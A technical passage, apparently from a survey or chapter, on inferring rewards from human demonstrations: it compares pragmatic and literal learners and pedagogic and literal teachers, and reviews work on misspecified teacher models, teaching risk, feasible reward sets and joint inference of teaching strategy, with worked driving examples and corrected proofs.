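2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), assuming that H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when the learner is R₀. Milli and Dragan call this an improving response. She doesn't have to be the best possible teacher.
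3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), assuming that R₀ is the best response to H₀.

Steps 2 and 3 together imply that a literal learner with a pedagogic teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic learner with a literal teacher. The proof doesn't depend on rewards or demonstrations, so the result holds in any game where the players share a payoff. It also holds at higher levels of reasoning, where H₂ with R₁ does at least as well as H₁ with R₂.

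The assumption in step 2 is deliberately weak to allow for human error, but it can still fail. The proportional rule, which Milli and Dragan offer as an example of how H₁ might behave, sometimes produces a worse teacher than H₀. Suppose there are two kinds of driver. Each takes her own favourite road 98% of the time and a shared road 2% of the time, and never takes the other's favourite. A literal learner is certain after seeing a favourite road and has to guess after seeing the shared one, so it identifies the driver 99% of the time. Under the proportional rule, a teacher weights her favourite road by 1 and the shared road by one half, so she takes the shared road a third of the time. The literal learner is then right only 83% of the time. R₁ interprets every road exactly as R₀ does here, so it is right 99% of the time with literal drivers, and the order of the two mismatches is reversed.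 A teacher who always picked the clearer road wouldn't cause this problem.

### Scoring the grass example

To put numbers on the ranking, we can score each learner by the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. The score is 0 if the learner is certain and right, and it falls without limit as the probability of the truth approaches zero. With this score, Bayes' rule is the best response for a learner that knows how its teacher behaves, as steps 1 and 3 require. The grass example, with the proportional rule for H₁, then gives these averages (the arithmetic is not in the paper):

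| Teacher and learner | Grass allowed | Grass not allowed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic teacher, pragmatic learner | −0.40 | −0.22 | −0.31 |
| Pedagogic teacher, literal learner | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.34 |
| Literal teacher, literal learner | −0.55 | −0.41 | −0.48 |
| Literal teacher, pragmatic learner | −0.80 | −0.22 | −0.51 |

When grass is forbidden, both teachers stay on the pavement, so the pragmatic learner's extra confidence helps it equally with either. When grass is allowed, a literal teacher still takes the pavement half the time, which misleads the pragmatic learner into assigning a probability of only one in five to grass being allowed.

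Other scores can change the result. If we average the probability given to the truth, without taking logarithms, the average with a literal teacher is 67% for the literal learner and 70% for the pragmatic one, which contradicts step 3. The theorem still holds because reporting an honest posterior is no longer the best response on that score. A learner does better by exaggerating its confidence, as R₁ happens to do. If the score counts only whether the learner's best guess is right, the two learners tie because they always make the same guess.

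### Which learner should a designer choose?

A designer can choose the learner but usually can't choose the teacher. Comparing the two mismatches changes both the learner and the teacher. In the table, a literal learner with a pedagogic teacher outperforms a pragmatic learner with a literal teacher by 0.17, but 0.14 of that comes from the better teacher.

It is more useful to compare the learners with the same teacher. If she is pedagogic, the pragmatic learner scores 0.027 more than the literal one. If she is literal, it scores 0.037 less. Let *p* be the probability that she is pedagogic. The two learners break even when

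$$0.027\,p = 0.037\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 0.57$$

Above 57%, the pragmatic learner is better on average. So the theorem doesn't imply that the literal learner is better for every teacher, or even for a typical mixture of teachers.

The break-even point also depends on how strictly the designer expects people to teach. In Milli and Dragan's version of the story, the learner expects the teacher always to walk on the grass when it is allowed. Any literal teacher will sometimes stay off the grass when it is allowed, which makes the learner certain, wrongly, that it is forbidden. The logarithmic score for that mistake is minus infinity. By this measure, a designer should use the strict pragmatic learner only if every teacher is sure to be pedagogic.

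With practical payoffs the answer can go either way. Suppose again that the learner can take a shortcut over the grass, which costs it 1 if grass is forbidden. After seeing the teacher on the pavement, a literal learner takes the shortcut and a pragmatic one (with the proportional rule) doesn't. The table shows the average reward for two values of the shortcut when grass is allowed:

| Teacher and learner | Shortcut worth 3 | Shortcut worth 2.2 |
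|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic teacher, pragmatic learner | 1.125 | 0.825 |
| Pedagogic teacher, literal learner | 1 | 0.6 |
| Literal teacher, literal learner | 1 | 0.6 |
| Literal teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The theorem holds in both columns. But if the shortcut is worth 3, the pragmatic learner is better only when more than 67% of teachers are pedagogic, and if it is worth 2.2, the threshold is 18%. The four pairs have the same order in both cases, so a designer who knew only that order couldn't work out which threshold applies.

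### A test with human demonstrations

The choice therefore depends a lot on how people actually teach. Milli and Dragan tested both learners on demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, which recruited 60 people. Each of the three colours could be safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible rewards. Each learner started with equal probabilities for all eight, watched one demonstration and guessed the most probable reward. A random guess would be right one time in eight.

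The learners used models from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. The literal learner assumed that people follow the Boltzmann rule at every step. The pragmatic learner assumed that they follow it for a modified reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \kappa\,\big(b_{t+1}(r) - b_t(r)\big)$$

Here *r*ₜ is the number of points for a step, and *b*ₜ(*r*) is the probability that a literal learner assigns to the true reward just before that step. The teacher gets a bonus whenever a step makes the literal learner more confident in the true reward, and κ sets the size of the bonus. This teacher is more realistic than the one in the grass example because she still cares about her own points.

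The theory predicts that the pragmatic learner should do best with people who are trying to teach. From the most accurate pair to the least, Milli and Dragan found:

1. literal learner, people asked to teach
2. pragmatic learner, people asked to teach
3. literal learner, people simply doing the task
4. pragmatic learner, people simply doing the task

The gap between the top and bottom pairs was significant and in the direction the theorem predicts. Within the top pair, the literal learner unexpectedly came out ahead of the pragmatic one. That difference was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that literal learners are better for people who are trying to teach, only that the pragmatic learner failed to gain a clear advantage in the situation it was designed for.

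When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic learner outperformed the literal learner, as expected. Its weaker performance with real people must therefore come from differences between those people and the model.

Some of the trouble might come from this particular model's settings. Ho and colleagues chose its parameters to make simulated paths look broadly like human ones, rather than to find the best fit. They simulated people doing the task with β = 12.5, but had the naive observer assume β = 0.33. Compared with an equally useful step onto a safe tile, a step that loses 2 points is about 70 billion times less likely at β = 12.5, but only about half as likely at β = 0.33. Milli and Dragan reused these parameters but didn't state which value their literal learner assumed. Better settings might improve a pragmatic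 learner's results on the same data, but they might also improve a literal learner's.

### People who teach only some of the time

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people asked to teach had simply done the task, so they checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model described each person better. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of those asked to do the task, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. These percentages are rough because each group had about 30 people.

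In a simulated group where 70% of teachers followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, about ten points lower than with purely pedagogic teachers. The literal learner's accuracy hardly changed.

People might also switch between teaching and doing within a single demonstration. To allow for this, Milli and Dragan mixed the two models at every step:

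$$P(a) = \alpha\, P_{\text{pedagogic}}(a) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{literal}}(a)$$

The best single value of α for the people asked to teach was 0.5, but even α = 0.01 and α = 0.99 fitted far better than the purely literal or purely pedagogic model. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a single step with almost no probability under a model can ruin that model's fit. Mixing in 1% of the other model prevents this, because every step then has at least a hundredth of the probability the other model gives it. The result suggests that each model fails to explain some of the moves people made.

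When all the simulated teachers had α = 0.5, the pragmatic learner was right 97% of the time. When each teacher instead had the α that best fitted one of the real people, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90% again, while the literal learner's was again unaffected. The individual values tended to cluster into a high group and a low group, so the average of 0.5 describes few people well.

This explains only part of the result. At 90%, the simulated pragmatic learner is still more accurate than the literal one, but with real people it was no longer more accurate. Milli and Dragan conclude that people differ from the pedagogic model in other, unidentified ways, and they consider this a better reason to use a literal learner than the mixture of teaching and doing is.

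That reason comes from the experiment, since the theorem covers only H₀ and H₁ and doesn't predict which learner will cope better with someone who is neither. The evidence that a literal learner is robust to unknown departures is one small data set in which people thought they were teaching another person, so the learner might do just as badly with different people or a different task.

### How a better prediction can give a worse inference

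Milli and Dragan found that giving the pragmatic learner the mixture model did not make it more accurate, even though that model describes people much better. They also proved that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse for inferring the reward.

Their proof uses nine observations, which can be restated as nine trips by two kinds of driver:

| | Main road | Ring road | Back streets |
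|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes turns (3 trips) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't mind turns (6 trips) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B also matches them for drivers who dislike turns, but reverses them for the others, predicting the ring road two times in three and the back streets one time in three.

To compare the models' predictions, we multiply together the probabilities each gives to the nine routes, given what kind of driver made each trip. This is the predictive likelihood:

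$$A: \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^6\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{64}{19683}, \qquad B: \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^5 = \tfrac{16}{19683}$$

Model A is four times better. Now suppose a learner sees only the routes and has to infer the kind of driver, starting from even odds. The inferential likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gives to the right answers. Under both models, the main road and the back streets identify the driver with certainty, so only the three trips on the ring road matter. Model A gives each kind of driver a probability of one half. Model B gives one third to a driver who dislikes turns and two thirds to one who doesn't mind. Hence

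$$A: \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{8} \approx 0.125, \qquad B: \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{27} \approx 0.148$$

Model B predicts the trips worse but identifies the drivers better. (The paper prints the last expression as (1/3)(2/3)³. That is 8/81, or about 0.099, which would reverse the conclusion. The exponent should be 2, because there are only three trips on the ring road.)

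Model A does worse at inference here because the learner's prior is wrong. The learner starts from even odds, but drivers who don't mind turns made twice as many trips as drivers who do. Model B's mistake about the ring road happens to cancel that error. With the correct odds of two to one, the inferential likelihood would be 0.148 for Model A and 0.128 for Model B, so Model A would be better at inference as well as prediction.

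A wrong prior can't explain the experiment's results, though. Each person demonstrated all eight rewards once, so the learner was right to start by giving them equal probabilities.

But a good predictor can be bad at inference even with a correct prior. Suppose two equally common kinds of driver prefer different routes. Both kinds drive fast on 90% of trips and take their preferred route on 60%. One model has the correct probabilities for speed but treats the choice between the two routes as a coin toss. Another has the correct probabilities for routes but treats speed as a coin toss. The first gives a typical trip a probability of 0.36 (geometric mean), compared with 0.26 for the second. Yet a learner using the first model can only guess which route the driver prefers, while a learner using the second can infer it correctly from one trip 60% of the time. Getting any aspect of behaviour right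 improves a model's predictive likelihood, but inferring the reward requires a model that is right about how behaviour changes with the reward.

Milli and Dragan suggest choosing a model by its inferential likelihood instead. This likelihood is harder to compute, because Bayes' rule requires comparing each candidate reward with all the others. It also requires demonstrations from people whose true reward is known. These are easy to get in a game where the experimenter sets the reward, but hard to get almost everywhere else. Milli and Dragan also suggest that a simple learner may be easier for people to understand, and therefore to teach well.

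### Results from other learners

The human observers who judged the coloured-tile demonstrations acted as the learners in a version of all four pairs. Ho and colleagues (2018) found that telling them to expect a lesson improved their judgements slightly, with no sign that this benefit depended on whether the demonstrator was really teaching. If people interpret lessons as R₁ does, those wrongly told to expect one should have done worse.

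This is only weak evidence against the theorem's practical importance. Telling someone that a demonstration is a lesson doesn't guarantee they will reason like R₁. The overall benefit was also barely significant, so the study could easily have missed a difference between the two kinds of demonstrator.

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) report a more striking result in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, though their learner works differently. They trained simulated robot arms to arrange three coloured blocks. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, and the teacher wants the blue block near the green one. A naive teacher may move the blue block to the other two, but then the goal could equally be to put it near the red one. A pedagogical teacher moves the green block to the blue one, leaving the red one behind.

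In this study, a pragmatic learner is one that earns a bonus in practice whenever it can tell from its own movements which goal it was pursuing. After each demonstration, the learner guessed the teacher's goal and the teacher told it whether it was right. The table shows how often learners inferred the right goal after training with different numbers of demonstrations per goal:

| Teacher and learner | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
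|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | 69.2% | 82.2% | 84.7% |
| Pedagogical teacher, literal learner | 49.6% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| Naive teacher, literal learner | 30.9% | 68.9% | 75.3% |
| Naive teacher, pragmatic learner | 61.3% | 76.3% | 76.0% |

With 100 demonstrations from a naive teacher, the pragmatic learner did about twice as well as the literal learner. It also did better than a literal learner with a pedagogical teacher. With more demonstrations, that second result reversed, in line with Milli and Dragan's theorem, but the pragmatic learner still did no worse than the literal one when both had a naive teacher.

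These results don't refute the theorem, because the literal learner here isn't a best response to the naive teacher. As Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note, their learner has no model of the teacher. It therefore can't wrongly assume that it is being taught. A designer may be able to improve a learner's goal recognition in this way without assuming that people teach.

### Does a pragmatic learner give people more control?

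In a direct reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what a person does, "regardless of modeling accuracy", and so gives her more control over the outcome. In their block game, for example, a literal learner may build the tall shape whatever the person does.

Suppose that 20% of people want the wide shape, the learner knows this, and everyone is perfectly rational. A literal teacher who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time and on top half the time, while a pedagogic one always starts on top. The paper's rewards then imply these averages:

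| Teacher and learner | Wants wide | Wants tall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic teacher, pragmatic learner | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic teacher, literal learner | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal teacher, literal learner | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal teacher, pragmatic learner | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

Milli and Dragan's ranking holds in this game too. Choosing the pragmatic learner gains 0.4 if the teacher is pedagogic and loses 0.4 if she is literal, so it pays off when more than half of teachers are pedagogic. If *b* is the share of people who want the wide shape, and *b* is below one third, the general break-even point is

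$$p = \frac{1-3b}{1-b}$$

This is 78% when *b* is 10% and 14% when *b* is 30%. As the wide shape becomes more common, the literal learner fails more people, and fewer real teachers are enough to justify the pragmatic learner.

Lazarski and Fisac's argument is about what a person could achieve, which these averages don't measure. In this sense, the pragmatic learner does give people more control. Someone who wants the wide shape has no first move that works with the literal learner, but with the pragmatic learner there is one for each shape. That move works even if the learner is wrong about how people usually behave, because its response depends only on the move it sees.

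But a person benefits from that control only if she uses the right move. If someone who wants the tall shape starts at the side out of habit, only the literal learner will build it. Lazarski and Fisac's theorem also covers only games where the best signals don't overlap and carry no penalty. They offer the broader claim about inaccurate models as another way to look at the problem and don't prove it in general.

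People might learn the right moves from experience. Someone whose robot builds the wrong shape might start on top next time, though someone who wants the wide shape from a literal learner has no better move to try. No one seems to have checked whether people adapt like this. Malik and colleagues' 12 participants used both kinds of robot, but the researchers told them which one expected to be taught. A more informative test would let people work out which kind they have, and record how often those who want the tall shape start on top before and after the robot first misunderstands them.

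## How far can a wrong model of the teacher shift the weights?

Every model of a demonstrator is wrong to some degree, even when the person isn't trying to teach. People are impatient, misjudge how machines move and make mistakes that the Boltzmann rule doesn't predict. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a nearly correct model can in theory still produce very wrong weights, but that the error in the weights is limited under certain assumptions.

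### A tiny error with a large effect

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the model of the teacher by the KL divergence between the teacher's real choices and the predicted ones, and the error in the weights by squared Euclidean distance. Their first theorem covers any task with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel, and any finite set of demonstrations. However small a divergence we allow, a possible teacher can stay within it in every situation and for every reward, yet the squared error in the weights is more than half the largest possible. Each recorded action is the one this teacher was most likely to take, so the result doesn't depend on unlikely demonstrations.

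The proof constructs this teacher by working backwards from the recording. Suppose she turned the wheel by exactly 10 degrees, from which the learner infers one set of weights. The proof picks true weights far from those. A teacher with these true weights behaves as the model predicts, except in a tiny band around 10 degrees, where her probability density is extremely high. The band is so narrow that it contains almost no probability, so the divergence stays tiny. But a maximum-likelihood learner uses the density at the exact angle it recorded, where its model is badly wrong.

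Hong and colleagues consider such a teacher unrealistic because she would vastly prefer 10 degrees to 10.1. The construction also needs continuous actions. The drive to the station has only two routes, so the probability of taking either one can't change much without a noticeable divergence.

### A limit on the damage

The second theorem is more encouraging:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\,D\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s,\theta^*)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s,\theta^*)\big)$$

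Here θ* denotes the true weights and θ̂ the inferred weights, and π* is the teacher's actual behavior and π̂ the behavior the model predicts. The right-hand side averages the divergence over the situations she meets. The constant *c* measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the weights change.

One assumption is that a single reward fits the data best, which excludes cases where the demonstrations leave the weights undetermined. The other is strong log-concavity, which requires *c* to be above zero. Roughly, once raising a weight starts to make an action less appealing, raising it further must not make the action more appealing again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. This condition can fail even in a small grid. Hong and colleagues give one in which going up is best when θ is between 0 and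 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

The limit on the squared distance is proportional to the divergence, so dividing the divergence by four only halves the limit on the distance. The limit can also be very loose. When the driver exaggerates her dislike of turns, the divergence is 0.067 and the learner's error in the penalty per turn is 0.17. If the learner considers only penalties between 0 and 1, *c* is 0.64 and the theorem limits the error to 0.46. If it considers penalties up to 2, *c* falls to 0.0016 and the limit rises to 9, which is useless. At high penalties the model gives the main road a probability close to 1, so its predictions barely depend on the exact penalty.

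The published proof has a gap. It drops one term on the grounds that a KL divergence can't be negative, but that term averages over actions chosen under the true weights rather than the inferred ones, so it isn't a KL divergence. With unlimited data, the bound can be rescued by a shorter argument:

$$\frac{c}{2}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \text{gain in fit from using } \hat\theta \text{ instead of } \theta^* \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_s\,D$$

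The gain in fit is the increase in the average log-probability that the learner's model gives to the teacher's actions. The first inequality follows from log-concavity. The second holds because no model can fit the teacher's behaviour better, on average, than her own probabilities do. The learner's model must be log-concave for this argument to hold, but the teacher need not meet any such condition.

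Hong and colleagues also give an upper bound on the divergence itself for two common biases, and the bound is again linear. If there are five actions, rewards are at most 1, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the teacher's is 0.8, the bound is 50. That is hundreds of times the divergence that the exaggerating driver produced.

Improving the model of the teacher lowers the upper limit on the error in the weights, but it doesn't strictly follow that the weights will steadily improve. In Milli and Dragan's example of the two kinds of driver, one model predicted behavior better than another but inferred the weights less accurately.

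### Biased teachers and beginners

The experiments were more reassuring than the theory. In a simulated grid, the teacher could go past lava that would trap her to reach a goal of unknown value, or settle for a nearer stop worth 1. Her moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated teachers underestimated this risk, and others were too impatient. In all three layouts, when the learner's model of the teacher diverged only slightly from her behavior, the error in the goal's inferred value was also small.

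In Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, Hong and colleagues again found that the error grew at most linearly with the divergence. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated teachers were wrong about how strongly the engines would push, and others were beginners, created by stopping a simulated pilot's training early.

Each beginner was a snapshot with a fixed level of skill, though. A real beginner improves between demonstrations, so her first and last flights follow different policies. She may also change how she teaches as she improves, which the experiment doesn't cover.

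Ten people then played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The more weight the model gave to the human policy, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position.

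This is good evidence against sudden failures in simple problems. But in every experiment the learner had only one number to infer, and the improving models were built partly from the right answer. A designer usually has more than one number to infer and doesn't have the right answer to build from.

### Which mistakes are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that two rewards can be far apart in Euclidean distance and still rank every policy the same way. They also call strong log-concavity opaque and say that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. They themselves study which mistakes in the teacher model are harmless when data are unlimited.

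Under one definition, a model of the teacher is robust to a mistake if every reward that would produce her actual behaviour under the model is equivalent to her true reward. The model must also be able to explain anything she might do, and must lead to an equivalent reward when it is correct. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

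| Teacher model | Mistakes that preserve the best policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong noise setting only |

Maximum causal entropy is a version of the maximum-entropy method in which the teacher values randomness at each step as well as reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in an earlier summary for general readers, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, described the optimality model as highly sensitive to mistakes and the Boltzmann model as robust to at least moderate ones.

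A wrong β is harmless if the learner infers all the reward weights, because it then changes only the reward's scale. The exaggerating driver, who behaved as if β were 2, ended up on a slower route because the learner's penalty per minute was fixed. The learner could explain the exaggeration only by raising the penalty per turn. If it had inferred both penalties from a variety of routes, it would have doubled both and chosen the right roads.

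None of the three models is robust to an error, however small, in the discount factor or in the belief about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate find this somewhat surprising for the discount factor, because designers often choose it fairly arbitrarily.

To see why, suppose the drive includes a café, and the learner's inferred reward gives 990 for arriving there and subtracts 1,000 for leaving one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts for 990, so the visit adds nothing to the total and the learner has no reason to reject this odd reward. If a machine then plans with a factor of 0.98, the loss counts for only 980, so each visit adds 10 and the machine will make a detour for it. With a larger reward and penalty, a much smaller difference in discounting would cause the same problem.

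The drawbridge example shows a similar problem with beliefs about the world, since its two rewards are equivalent only while the bridge is up half the time. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards can be indistinguishable under the standard models for one set of dynamics or discounting, yet as far apart as possible, by a STARC distance, when the dynamics or discounting differ only slightly.

The biased teachers in Hong and colleagues' experiments had these same faults, yet the errors grew only gradually. The results differ because Skalse and Abate allow the reward to be any function of the situation, the action and the outcome, whereas a learner that can only move a landing pad left or right cannot represent the café. Restricting the reward to a few features therefore prevents some large errors, provided they are the right features.

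### When the learner looks at the wrong features

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a learner that can't see everything the teacher cares about. They define the teaching risk as

$$\rho = \max_{v:\;Av=0,\;\lVert v\rVert\le 1} \; w^*\cdot v$$

The list *w\** contains the true weights, scaled to length 1, and the matrix *A* turns the true features into those the learner sees. The learner can't see a change *v* in the true features if *Av* = 0. The risk is 0 if no such change matters to the teacher and 1 if the learner can't see anything she cares about.

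Our driver's weights of −1 per minute and −0.5 per turn become −0.89 and −0.45 after scaling. A learner that sees minutes but not turns has a teaching risk of 0.45, and one that sees only turns has a risk of 0.89.

If the learner's average feature totals are within ε of the teacher's, as far as it can see, then the true rewards of their policies differ by less than

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} + \rho \times \text{diam}$$

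where diam is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ corrects for any stretching or shrinking of the visible features. Better copying reduces the first term but does nothing to the second. Suppose a third route to the station takes 12 minutes and has six turns. A learner that sees only minutes can't distinguish it from the main road, and would cost the driver 3 units by taking it. The formula gives a limit of 3.16 in her units, so it is nearly tight here.

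A helpful teacher may demonstrate less than her best behaviour to rule out the learner's worst outcome. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right, and a learner that can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. An expert goes right and moves between the last two cells, but the learner could match what it sees equally well by staying in the two leftmost cells. If the teacher instead moves between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner's worst way of matching her is to move between the middle cell and the one to its left.

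Haug and colleagues also prove, under a technical condition, that whenever the risk is above zero, the teacher's best behaviour looks imperfect under every reward the learner can represent. A designer could easily mistake this apparent imperfection for noise or for teaching. Another demonstration won't fix the problem, so Haug and colleagues propose that the teacher also tell the learner about missing features, starting with those that reduce the risk most.

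### A set of rewards instead of one answer

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling the teacher's mistakes. For each teacher *k*, someone declares a limit ε on how much reward she gives up compared with the best possible policy. The learner then keeps every reward *r* that is consistent with all the limits:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every teacher } k$$

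Suppose the driver takes the main road on three mornings out of four, the penalty per minute is known, and the declared limit on her average loss is 0.3. The penalty per turn must then be between 0.27 and 0.53, because a higher penalty would make her mornings on the back streets lose too much, and a lower one would do the same for her mornings on the main road. This range includes the true penalty of 0.5, at which she loses 0.25 on average. If the declared limit is only 0.2, the range stops at 0.47 and the learner rules out the true penalty.

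Kim and colleagues assume that the limits never rule out the rewards they want to recover, so adding teachers can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. They prove that the set can shrink to rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no teacher is close to optimal, as long as the teachers' weaknesses vary enough for their demonstrations to rule out the wrong rewards.

The test used a grid with 20 portals, and each simulated teacher knew how to use only one. The error was how far the truly best policy fell short of the best possible score under the recovered reward. It dropped from 0.389 with one teacher to 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy learner barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the routes most teachers took as the ones they preferred.

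In a second test, a small language model learned from five simulated teachers who each knew one arithmetic tool. It preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy version. Scoring every answer equally would have given 50%.

The set always includes useless rewards, such as one that values everything equally. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward that best separates the teachers from a policy known to be poor. They admit that the limits may be unknown in practice and suggest adjusting them by trial and error. This is hard to do reliably without some other way to check the reward.

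### What a strategic teacher changes

All these results treat the teacher's behaviour as given, but a strategic teacher systematically departs from the learner's model of them, in ways that depend on the learner.

A teacher who signals may not have a log-concave policy, but the linear bound can still apply because, with unlimited data, only the learner's model has to be log-concave. If she changes her approach along the way, the same argument applies to her average behaviour. However, the bound depends on the divergence between her teaching and the model, which a designer can't calculate without knowing how she teaches. If she does something to which the model gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite and there is no bound.

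It is harder to defend the expectation that a better model will give better weights, because Hong and colleagues kept the human policy fixed while they improved the model. Suppose a designer notices that the driver exaggerates and sets β to 2. The driver takes the main road on 88% of mornings, so the learner now correctly infers a penalty of 0.5 per turn. But if she sees that the system now interprets her choices correctly and goes back to driving normally, the learner will infer 0.42. None of these studies tested what happens when teachers respond to a change in the model.

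The worst case is also harder to dismiss when the teacher is strategic. It requires her departures to fall exactly on the recorded actions, which would be an odd coincidence if she weren't trying to influence the learner. But a strategic teacher chooses those actions for their effect on the learner. If she is helpful, she will use this to reduce the error, but the first theorem doesn't rule out the worst case if she isn't.

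The driver who deliberately takes the back streets one morning in four meets Skalse and Abate's condition for the Boltzmann model, because she still takes her best route most often. The learner would therefore still infer the correct best policy for that choice. The teacher in the paperclip game doesn't meet the condition when θ is 0.49, because she always makes one of each even though two staples would be worth more on her own turn.

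A literal learner may have a deeper problem, because it leaves itself out of its model of the world, while a strategic teacher plans for the learner to act on what it sees. This closely resembles a mistake about where actions lead, and none of the standard models is robust to that kind of mistake. The theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it compares teachers who face the same set of situations, and here the learner's beliefs would have to be part of the situation.

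The limit based on teaching risk still holds because it doesn't require an optimal demonstration. But it compares the learner with what the teacher demonstrated, and a learner that copies her feature totals will also copy her deliberate sacrifices. Haug and colleagues also assume that the teacher knows which features the learner sees, and people are often unsure what a robot perceives.

Feasible sets suit a strategic teacher best because they assume only a limit on how much reward she gives up, whatever her reason. In the paperclip game, a helpful teacher never gives up more than 0.11 in reward on her own turn. If she makes one paperclip and one staple, a learner that assumes this limit infers that θ is between 0.445 and 0.555, which is almost exactly what it would infer if it knew her strategy.

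That limit came from solving the game. The limit for real people would have to be measured, and the experiments in *Showing versus Doing* didn't measure it.

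## Can the learner work out how it is being taught?

A designer who can't measure how people teach might leave the question to the learner, which could infer the teaching strategy along with the reward. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, propose a learner that keeps a joint belief, a probability for every combination of reward weights θ and teaching strategy φ. After the person takes action *a* in situation *s*, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

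$$b'(\theta,\varphi) \;\propto\; P(a \mid s,\theta,\varphi)\; b(\theta,\varphi)$$

A standard learner is the special case in which one strategy has all the probability from the start.

In one example, a robot sorts screws into short and long. Only the human teacher knows the boundary, and each round she points to one screw that counts as short. A careful teacher tends to pick the longest of the short screws, which nearly reveals the boundary, while a casual one picks any short screw.

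Several picks can reveal which kind of teacher she is. Suppose there are ten screws, of lengths 1 to 10, and the robot starts with equal odds for every boundary and for both strategies. If she points to the screw of length 5 three times, the probability that she is careful rises to 65%. If she points to lengths 1, 3 and 5, it falls to 36%. (These figures are not in the paper but follow from its formulas.)

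Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 people and found that the joint learner made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed everyone used the same strategy. When 90% of people were careful but the joint learner wrongly started with even odds, it still did better over time than a robot that assumed everyone was careful.

### Inferring weights and strategy together

In their second simulation, the learner inferred reward weights. Each simulated person labelled every square of an 8-by-8 grid with the move she would make there. The reward was a weighted sum of 4, 8 or 16 features. Her strategy was a number between −1 and 1. At 0 she followed the ordinary Boltzmann rule, at 1 she leaned towards neighbouring squares with high rewards, and at −1 she leaned towards those with low ones.

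In all nine combinations of feature count and noise level, the joint learner lost less reward than learners that assumed −1 or 1. Its weights were also more accurate in eight of them. It still performed well when some of the moves were completely random, although none of its models allowed for such moves.

But the comparison was rather generous. Strategies were spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the obvious fixed guess was 0, which is also what standard IRL assumes. Losey and O'Malley tested only the two extremes.

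When people made few mistakes, the joint learner couldn't distinguish between strategies above 0, because they led to similar demonstrations. This is harmful if two strategies look alike because the rewards differ, but not if they would look alike whatever the reward.

### Careful teacher or strong dislike?

The drive to the station can produce exactly this case. Suppose the driver's penalty per turn is either mild (0.5) or strong (0.67), and the learner knows her penalty per minute. She may be a literal teacher with β = 1, or a careful one who chooses as if β were 2 to make her preference clear. She would take the main road on these shares of mornings:

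| | Mild dislike of turns | Strong dislike of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Literal teacher | 73% | 88% |
| Careful teacher | 88% | 98% |

After 100 mornings, 88 of them on the main road, a joint learner that started with equal odds has practically ruled out the explanations that predict 73% and 98%. It gives the other two 50% each, and another thousand mornings won't separate them. If the designer had set the initial probability that she is literal to 80%, the learner would give 80% to the strong dislike, however long it watched.

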